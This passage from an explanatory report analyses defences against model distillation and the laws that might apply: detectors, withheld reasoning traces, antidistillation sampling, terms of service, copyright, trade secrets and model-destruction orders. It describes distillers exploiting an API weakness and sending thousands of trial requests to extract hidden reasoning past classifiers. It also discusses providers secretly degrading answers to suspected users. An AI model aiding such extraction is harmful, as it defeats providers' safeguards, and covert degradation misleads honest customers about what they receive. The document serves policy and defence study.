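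Detectors can mistake honest customers for distillers. When Khilar simulated a team using ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the three detectors raised an alarm in 87–100% of weeks. They detect a coordinated change of topic, which benchmarking also produces.

Relayed requests may be beyond this method altogether, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Suppose that in a share π of weeks some innocent group behaves exactly as the campaign would, and that the detector catches the campaign with probability β. It will then also flag the innocent group with probability β, so it raises a false alarm in at least πβ of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

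β ≤ α / π

If lookalike groups appear in 20% of weeks and the tolerance for false alarms is 1%, the detector can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Moonshot's relayed requests came from real users doing real tasks, so they may look much like other users' requests. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a relay that forwarded only the most valuable requests might still stand out.

In these experiments, campaigns that escaped detection improved the student model less. A very small model gained 10.4 points on school mathematics from 3,000 questions that the detectors could catch, but at most 4.4 points from any campaign that escaped them all. The undetected campaigns did not have enough questions that were both useful and natural. A company with its own customers does not have this shortage. The experiments also covered only one very small student model and one test.

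Topic analysis seems more useful as a supplement to other ways of linking accounts. Khilar's method found 96–100% of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them and the total number. A provider that has linked some accounts through payment records could use the method to look for the rest, though the provider would not normally know the total.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training, usually by withholding the reasoning trace and returning only a summary. Anthropic tested this by training student models on Claude Opus 4.8's outputs. According to 许, the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, after training on full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries. The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so readers can't calculate how much of the gain the summaries kept. If the starting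 score had been 60% (an invented figure), they would have kept 58%.

Even the advantage of training on full traces may not last through reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies measured the student straight after distillation, although a serious developer would go on to reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on material derived from summaries and compared it with a copy trained on full traces. The full-trace copy was ahead at first, but after reinforcement learning the two scored about the same on the harder mathematics tests. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

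This fits the earlier point that traces matter most for starting reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if its outputs contain enough to rebuild an approximate trace. Leaving out more would hurt honest users, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller. But Javaheri and colleagues ran all their tests in mathematics and applied reinforcement learning only to models with 3 billion weights or fewer. Anthropic's student models may have been much larger, and nobody has published how further training affects its 8.6-point gap.

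Distillers have also obtained the hidden traces themselves. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a weakness in how its API refers back to earlier reasoning. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail if the distiller can keep trying. An unnamed developer sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

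Anthropic has since tried to stop these attempts. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning on its newest models, and older models can't read a newer one's traces. A classifier blocks requests that try to extract reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep sending such requests, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. At 20 cents each, 12,000 attempts would cost $2,400, so the charge alone won't deter experiments, but someone making millions of attempts would notice it more.

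On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the figure as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If that is right, it is the best result any provider has announced, but it would not include extraction by methods Anthropic doesn't detect.

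The remainder could still be useful. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million. At 50 exchanges per task, that is about 30,000 tasks, more than enough to repeat some of the coding experiments described earlier, such as the one with 8,100 trajectories per teacher. Ten per cent would be about 300,000 tasks. This conversion is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges.

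These controls also burden honest customers. Some developers have to update their software to work with the new restrictions. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, but on a hypothetical service with 100 million honest requests a day, that could mean almost 100,000 errors a day. Anthropic charges for the wrongly blocked requests too.

Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A trillion output tokens would sell for $40 million at Claude Fable 5.2's price, though much of the traffic was probably cheaper, and payments from stolen cards don't count as real revenue. But distillers are often paying customers, so a provider makes more money in the short run by doing nothing about them.

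### Changing answers without telling the customer

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the user about these changes, and Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, finds this secrecy the most striking part. The agencies reason that a distiller who knew would go elsewhere.

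Secretly degrading the model's outputs has an advantage over a ban, because the distiller keeps spending money on worse data. But the agencies also write that the Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. For code, even a simple check is effective, because a distiller can run each program and discard those that fail. Shallower reasoning that still leads to working code would be harder to notice.

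*DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defence configurations that change a model's output and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

The bigger problem is that a customer suspected by mistake may never find out that the provider has quietly weakened their answers, whereas a blocked customer can complain. If a provider degraded the answers it gave Khilar's benchmarking team, for example, the team would publish scores that are too low and not know why. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes, but a provider first has to recognise who these people are. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user might reasonably wonder about the quality of their own answers now that the recommendation is public.

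Anthropic had already distinguished between visible and invisible safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. According to its announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), users can see when the company intervenes against distillation attempts. Separate, invisible safeguards make Claude less effective at helping users develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that these invisible safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions.

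### Text that is bad to learn from

A more ambitious approach is to give everyone the same text, but write it so that a student model learns little from it. The best-known attempt is Savani and colleagues' *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The teacher usually has several reasonable choices for each token, and the method favours those that would most impair a student model trained on the text.

The provider doesn't know who the student will be, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Let p(t) be the probability that the stand-in gives to token t, and let ℓ be its loss on some test, such as mathematics problems. The gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity changes as each weight changes. A small training step on t moves the weights along ∇log p(t), which changes the test loss by approximately

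η ∇ℓ · ∇log p(t)

where η is the step size. If the result is positive, learning from t makes the stand-in worse at the test. The teacher, whose own probability for the token is q(t), then chooses its next token using the score

log q(t) + λ ∇ℓ · ∇log p(t)

and the setting λ determines how much weight the harm gets. Suppose the teacher would pick one token 60% of the time and another 40%, and that the second term is 0 for the first token and 1 for the other (invented numbers). The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e, or 1.09, so the teacher now picks it 64% of the time. Both tokens were plausible, so a reader would notice nothing.

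Computing this product separately for every token would be slow. But it equals the rate at which log p(t) changes as the weights move along ∇ℓ, so the provider can shift the stand-in's weights slightly in that direction and compare its probabilities before and after. This estimates the product for every token at once.

With a larger λ, the teacher starts choosing tokens to which it assigns low probability, and it reasons less well. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, with a teacher of 1.5 billion weights and a student of 0.5 billion. The teacher's performance fell by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students were worse than normal straight after distillation, but with the two milder strengths, almost none of that difference remained after reinforcement learning. Those students also beat one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered text had still helped them. The greatest strength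 did lasting damage to the student, mostly because the teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

Other methods rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its rewritten traces cut a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to about 10%, which is close to guessing. This result may not hold if a developer then trains the student with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that included this step.

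Researchers are still working out how to judge these defences. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that measuring a teacher's accuracy is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer through text that customers would not want to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that a defence's changes to the teacher's output must also be hard to spot, so its method alters only a few influential parts of each trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the field has no shared definition of what an attacker can do. It also reports that defences in related areas often worked against a fixed attacker but failed against one who adapted.

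These methods have limited practical value for now. They are designed for providers that show full reasoning traces, and the leading American companies no longer show them.

### Where blocked distillers go

Controls can also work as designed and still only displace distillers. Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after a ban, and Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to less protected models.

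One of the models Zhipu moved to was Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, so a provider has to protect every model it still sells. The five Claude models that 许 names among those using the new classifier are all newer than Opus 4.6. Moving to an older teacher may hurt the distiller little, since the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

A single company can't restrict access to its competitors' models, so Anthropic is urging other developers and the platforms that host models to build similar defences. The agencies recommend that these companies share information about suspicious accounts, since a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't settle who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

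Khilar suggests that a provider might find a campaign by slowing down a suspicious group at randomly chosen times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this method needed twelve weeks and caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with automatic backup accounts 82–98% of the time.

### Keeping the best model back

Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. This is unsurprising, because a short list of known customers is easy to check and a proxy service can't hide its traffic among thousands of strangers. Credentials stolen from an approved customer would still be a risk, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices.

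Restricted release is probably the most reliable of these controls, and also the most harmful to honest users, because it keeps out nearly all of them along with the distillers. It mainly delays distillation, since distillers can try to learn from a model of similar ability once the company sells one to everyone.

### The late arrival of GLM-5.5

If the controls work, Chinese developers should release models later or release worse ones. The first public sign of this came on 26 November, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two anonymous people familiar with the matter said Zhipu had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

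The same article describes an American rule on access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November and is easy to confuse with the first cause. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the person said the rule could delay the release further, to early 2027 or later. Moonshot also warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power, but that isn't evidence of how well the safeguards work.

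The timing fits, since OpenAI shut down a large campaign in late July and Anthropic tightened its defences from the end of August. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, who said "partly". GLM-5.5 is also designed to have about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's GLM-5.4, and a developer scaling up that much could easily miss its schedule for other reasons.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that's true, the delay has set Zhipu back less than one would expect from the missed date. We won't learn much more about the safeguards from a later launch of GLM-5.5, because by then the chip rule may have slowed it as well.

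## Can terms of service or the law stop it?

A distiller who loses an account can open another, so technical controls would deter more people if they were backed by the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. But a company that sells answers to the public, and often assigns its rights in those answers to the customer, may struggle to control how people use them. American law is more useful against false accounts and stolen API keys than against distillation itself.

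### What the terms say

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, forbid using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms also ban extracting outputs automatically and bypassing rate limits. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for companies and API customers, contain a similar ban on developing competing models, with exceptions for models that classify data and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models.

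Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to develop any competing product or service, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Taken literally, this might cover training a spam filter. The narrower commercial terms mention only competing models, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. The commercial terms also forbid helping anyone else do what they ban.

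Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected similar clauses from other developers. The table combines some of them with newer terms and with DeepSeek's licence for R1:

| Model or service | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2026) | Banned if they compete with OpenAI |
| Claude, consumer terms (2025) | Banned for competing products, and perhaps for any AI model |
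| Gemini API (2024) | Banned if they compete with Google's services |
| Microsoft's AI services (2024) | Banned for any other AI service |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Banned for any other large language model |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Allowed |

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's rules depend on the Llama version. The original Llama 3 licence banned using the model's outputs to train other models, so a developer who did so in mid-2024 broke the licence, as Legal Layer points out in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*. The licence for Llama 3.1, released that July, allowed it. Researchers in Bath, including Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), compared five providers' terms and found that the restrictions vary a lot in strictness and precision.

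OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in the outputs, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer follows its terms, so it could argue that a customer who broke them by distilling its model never received those rights. That argument would help only if Anthropic had rights in the outputs in the first place.

### Does anyone own the answers?

Copyright probably can't stop distillation, because American law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In January 2025, the Office had also concluded that writing a prompt normally doesn't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. So a typical answer from Claude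 or ChatGPT probably has no copyright. If a customer rewrites the answer enough to gain a copyright, that copyright belongs to the customer.

The provider may own a copyright in its software, but a distiller doesn't copy that software. The provider's claim to the weights is weaker because, as Henderson and Lemley suggest, courts could see them as purely functional. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) traces this limit on copyright to an 1879 case in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book on bookkeeping did not cover the method it described. A student model likewise learns how to do something without copying the teacher's code.

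Patents can protect methods, but they are also poorly suited to stopping distillation. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* notes that the patents on distillation belong to Google and others, not Anthropic. To enforce a patent on a model's design, the owner would have to show that the student model uses that design internally, which similar answers don't prove.

The doubt about whether weights can be copyrighted also affects open-weight licences. A copyright licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in Llama's weights, Meta can enforce its naming rule only as a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to that contract.

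### Who agreed, and what did it cost?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the terms don't "run with" the output, as Henderson and Lemley put it. LMSYS trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, so it didn't need an OpenAI account to collect them. SenseTime allegedly bought its Claude transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic's commercial terms also ban helping others do what they prohibit, so Anthropic would have a claim against a reseller that had accepted them, but it would have to find the reseller first.

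If a developer's employees opened the accounts themselves, the provider has a better case. It still has to prove who opened them, and tests of the finished model can rarely prove that the developer trained it on the provider's answers. OpenAI might not need to prove the training if it relied on its separate ban on automated extraction, which a distiller breaks by collecting the answers.

Damages would also be hard to prove. A court normally awards what the breach cost the claimant, and a distiller who paid for every answer has left no bill unpaid. The provider would have to show that it lost customers to the student model. Suppose the student's developer won $100 million of business from the provider, but would have won $70 million with a model built without distillation (invented figures). The breach then cost the provider at most $30 million in sales. Proving that number would require showing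 how much distillation improved the student, which nobody has measured for any of the disputed models. If the distiller used stolen cards, the unpaid bills would be much easier to add up than lost sales.

A court order to stop distilling a model might help its developer more than damages would. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to arbitration but let OpenAI ask a court for such an order. The order could be effective against an American competitor, but a company in Hangzhou with no American assets could probably ignore it.

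### Can a contract do what copyright doesn't?

Even if the right person agreed to the terms, federal copyright law may override them under a rule called preemption. In May 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the social network X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X didn't own its users' posts, and the judge would not let it use state law to control copying in ways that copyright law didn't allow it to. OpenAI is in a similar position if it assigns outputs to its customers and then tries to restrict how those customers copy them.

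Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts. Legal Layer cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which enforced a software licence restricting the use of data that copyright didn't protect, and *Bowers v. Baystate*, which enforced a ban on reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley therefore say the result depends partly on which federal circuit hears the case. OpenAI's consumer terms specify the courts of San Francisco, where X lost, although other judges there don't have to follow that ruling.

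McCabe wants judges to look more closely at any of these contracts that give a company exclusive control over learning that copyright law deliberately leaves unowned, though he doesn't think the contracts are illegitimate. A clause against training on outputs would be an obvious candidate for that scrutiny. Rules against sharing accounts or evading rate limits should be safer, because they concern access to the provider's computers more than copying its text.

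### Can a public answer reveal a secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A closed model's weights easily qualify. But the model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account, and American law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) says that trade secret law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive, and prohibits it only when it involves some other legal violation.

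The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The appeals court said each quote was public, but taking so many by machine could still be improper because no person could have gathered them by hand. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by a lawyer at the Boston firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, disagrees, because Compulife had a private database to protect and also alleged that the defendants had copied its code.

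Sokhansanj has the better argument on ordinary answers. With enough insurance quotes, a competitor could rebuild Compulife's database entry by entry. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are a larger collection, but Claude's weights don't contain a list of answers to reassemble. Legal Layer, which favours the providers, concedes that inferring how a product works from what it does is close to the definition of reverse engineering.

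Legal Layer mainly argues that the right to reverse engineer protects people who hold a product free of restrictions, while an API customer has accepted a ban on building competing models. It concludes that someone who knowingly breaks that ban should lose the protection. This is the best available answer to Henderson and Lemley, although Legal Layer doesn't respond to them directly. If the argument succeeded, a clause that was weak as a contract could still support a trade secret claim. Hrdy's *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* likewise notes that courts have treated data scraping as improper, especially when the terms of use prohibited it.

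The objection is that any company could then add a sentence to its terms and cancel a right that Congress deliberately protected. Legal Layer accepts that a court might treat the matter as only a breach of contract if the distiller had used an honest account.

A trade secret claim is stronger for hidden reasoning, because a provider that shows customers only summaries and blocks attempts to get the rest is taking steps to protect a secret. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that it would matter if distillers could obtain the full reasoning that providers keep private, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that distillers had tried to get it, and Anthropic said several had succeeded. A defendant could still argue that one worked solution to a mathematics problem is not a secret, so the provider would probably have to base its claim on the whole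 collection of reasoning.

Trade secret law can also apply to people who never agreed to the terms, if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. It's unclear whether that could include a startup that downloads Kimi K3, and Beck Reed Riden leaves a similar question open. Anthropic's public accusations make it harder for the startup to claim it had no warning, but they aren't proof, and Legal Layer thinks such knowledge would be very difficult to show in practice.

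### False accounts and stolen keys

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits, but breaking a website's terms generally does not violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A distiller with a genuine, paid account is in much the same position.

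Sokhansanj thinks people could violate the CFAA by using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxy access to get around a provider's ban. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records. Using a stolen API key looks very similar. The comparison is less clear for a new account opened under an invented name, because the provider did give that account access.

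Henderson and Lemley expected the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to be of little help to developers. They wrote in 2024 about terms of use in general, more than a year before Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their doubts still apply to someone who breaks the terms from a genuine account, but less to an organised effort to evade bans.

Paying for model access with a stolen card is a crime regardless of how the outputs are used, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to explain distillation to a jury. But the proxy service usually steals the cards and keys, and the developer training on the outputs is its customer. To convict the developer, the prosecutor would have to show that it knew about the theft or took part. Just Security adds that the United States would find it hard to enforce criminal charges against people in China.

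In Europe, legality also depends heavily on how someone got the data. According to Legal Layer, the EU's trade secrets directive allows reverse engineering but lets a contract forbid it. The EU's copyright exception for data mining applies only to works the user can lawfully access, so it wouldn't cover someone who got access with false credentials.

### The missing test case

No AI developer seems to have sued anyone for distilling its model. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to court to enforce their terms, and Beck Reed Riden wrote in spring 2026 that it knew of no published decision directly on the subject. Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed that the defendant had stolen trade secrets by jailbreaking a model, but the parties settled before the court ruled on that claim.

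One of the closest pending disputes is over licensed data. In November 2025, the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, which makes an AI research tool, for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) reports that Fastcase accuses Alexi of using data licensed for limited purposes to build a competing product. Alexi's chief executive denies wrongdoing and blames a misunderstanding of the agreement. The case may show how courts treat limits on using data to build an AI product, but Fastcase knew who Alexi was and had negotiated a licence with it, unlike Anthropic when a customer signs up under a false name.

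xAI may be a more suitable defendant for OpenAI. At a 2026 trial over OpenAI's change from charity to business, Elon Musk testified that xAI, his company, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. xAI is American, so a court could question its staff and make it pay. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued over this. It may not want to risk a ruling that its clause is unenforceable, because even an untested clause discourages cautious companies.

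### Can companies that scraped the web complain?

The companies are themselves being sued over their use of other people's writing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright. In one of them, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50 million from Anthropic for training on the lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms let the companies train on a customer's conversations unless the customer opts out, but forbid the customer to train a competitor on the replies.

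American AI companies' own copying of other people's work would not give distillers much of a defence in court. American judges can refuse an order to a claimant with "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to concern the same dispute. Just Security also argues that training on web pages is different from running tens of thousands of false accounts, and that people whose work American companies copied can sue them in American courts. It concedes that the companies may have broken many websites' terms when they collected the data.

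If an AI company such as OpenAI persuaded a court that terms of service control who may train on a text, publishers whose terms ban scraping could use the ruling against the company.

In 2025, two federal judges found that training a language model on books could be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Distillers could use the same reasoning if a provider claimed copyright in its model's outputs. However, a Delaware judge rejected the defence for Ross, a startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court has since ruled against Ross too, but stressed that the case was not about generative AI. The outcome supports the idea that training a direct competitor is harder to defend as fair use than other training, but it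 may not apply to distillation, because Westlaw's text was written by people rather than generated by a model.

### Do the clauses suppress competition?

A clause that forbids customers to compete is obviously open to challenge under competition law. Henderson and Lemley think courts are even less likely to enforce such clauses than bans on harmful uses. They also consider them bad policy, because the clauses deter honest researchers and give companies something like a copyright where the law deliberately provides none. Sokhansanj worries that stronger rights over outputs would concentrate AI in the few companies with enough computing power and user data.

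*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of two companies to study the economics of distillation. The distiller saves on data and can undercut the company that built the teacher. Users can benefit because better models reach the market, but if undercutting became severe enough, companies might invest less in new teachers, and users would eventually lose too.

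Competitors bound by these clauses can still train on human writing, on their own models' outputs, or on the outputs of models such as R1, whose developers allow it. The strongest closed model is also often not the best teacher, so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI's clause alone keeps a competitor out of the market. It would be easier to prove exclusion if the developers of every good teacher model imposed the same ban.

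### What Washington has done

The White House has not tried to outlaw distillation itself. An April 2026 memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, condemned mass distillation campaigns from China but distinguished them from the small-scale distillation that AI companies routinely use, according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (2026). Kratsios has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

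That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further in May 2025, when he urged Congress to make intentional distillation a crime if it breaks a provider's terms. Under his proposal, a private company could change what counts as a crime at any time by rewriting its terms.

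Just Security wants the government to use powers it already has, in three steps:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence, rarely granted, before selling to a listed company.
2. Declare a national emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities, then sanction the staff and proxy services involved and cut the developers off from American cloud computing.
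3. If they continue, freeze the developers' assets under American control and ban Americans from dealing with them.

To add a company to the Entity List, the US government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy, so it could act without settling the copyright or trade secret questions. But Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list stops honest suppliers from selling to Zhipu, but it does little about a proxy service that hides who the customer is.

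The government has hesitated even over that step. Reuters reported in June that an interagency committee had agreed in 2025 to list DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies as security risks, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

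On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced tighter limits on selling AI chips to overseas data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers will need new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The limits are meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips abroad.

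This rule covers chips, not distillation. A chip shortage would slow the large reinforcement learning runs that follow distillation. But distillation itself needs few of the developer's own chips, so the rule may give some developers more reason to distil.

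## Can a transfer be undone once it has happened?

If a court ever ruled that a developer had unlawfully distilled a model, the provider might want money and the removal of the copied ability. Removing it could require deleting the answers the developer collected, the student's weights on the developer's servers, copies of those weights downloaded by others, and models others have built from the student.

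| What to delete | Who could delete it | Who could order it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected answers | The developer, and any reseller with a copy | A court or regulator with power over each holder | Sworn statements and searches of the holder's storage |
| Student's weights inside one company | The developer and its cloud provider | A court or regulator with power over them | Sworn statements, searches, and tests of whether the company's products still use the model |
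| Published weights | Everyone who downloaded them | No single authority | Searches of public sites, which can't reveal private copies |
| Descendants | Whoever built each one | A court or regulator in each builder's country | Weight tests, or much weaker behavioural tests if the builder used only the student's text |

Deleting the answers alone would leave the student's abilities intact, because a model doesn't need its training data after training. A developer that deleted only the student could use the answers to train a replacement for a few per cent of the original cost. In the earlier cost example, 800,000 answers cost about $161,000 to collect, while fine-tuning a small student on them would cost at most about $4,000. At about four characters per token, the answers would take up roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

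### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required several companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In an early case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had switched on facial recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with its users' pictures. The reasoning, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, is that a model's functions come from the data it learned from, so a company that deletes only the data still benefits from it.

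The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the order gave Everalbum 90 days to comply and covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, told the FTC that it had complied. Mintz cites this as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but its evidence is the company's own report.

In 2022, the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had allegedly collected children's data without proper parental consent. The order required WW to destroy the models it had developed with that data and confirm this in a statement "sworn under penalty of perjury" (*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information*, 2022).

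The third case, in 2023, involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave the company 45 days to destroy the pictures and any models derived from them. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, distinguishes between orders based on how a company got its data and orders based on how it used its system. A distillation case would be more like Everalbum's than Rite Aid's, because the complaint would be about how the developer got the data.

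The phrase "in whole or in part" could have drastic effects in such a case. Anthropic's February report attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of V3's pre-training data. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned a model of V3's size on them, an order with Everalbum's wording would require it to destroy the whole model. A judge might think that excessive and let the company keep the version it saved before fine-tuning.

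### How far the orders reach

American courts could punish Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid for ignoring an order or lying about it. Rite Aid, a Delaware corporation based in Philadelphia, also admitted the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction and waived its right to appeal.

The order was much weaker for outside companies that had received the pictures or models from Rite Aid. Rite Aid had to identify them within 60 days, tell them to delete the material, demand written confirmation and forward any replies to the FTC. It did not have to contact government agencies. Moonshot could not send the same demand to everyone who had downloaded one of its models, because it wouldn't know who they all were.

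In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money to pay for their App Store purchases. The PIPC (2025) found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) calls the order a rare cross-border enforcement move. The commission did not explain in its announcement how it would check that the model had been destroyed.

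In April 2025 the same regulator also ordered DeepSeek to erase data that the company had unlawfully sent abroad, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The order concerned the privacy of people using DeepSeek's app, not distillation. No regulator or court seems to have ordered a developer to destroy a model because it was distilled without permission.

Privacy law might still offer a way to undo a transfer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and Xiaomi saved their own customers' conversations to make training data with Claude. If a regulator found that the companies had no right to use those conversations, it could order them to destroy the resulting models, as South Korea did with Alipay. It would not have to decide whether distillation is legal. China's internet regulator has power over Moonshot and is already investigating it, but the regulator's reported concern is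 the data that reached Anthropic.

The FTC may be losing interest in these orders. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options were still on the table (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion, even though OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014.

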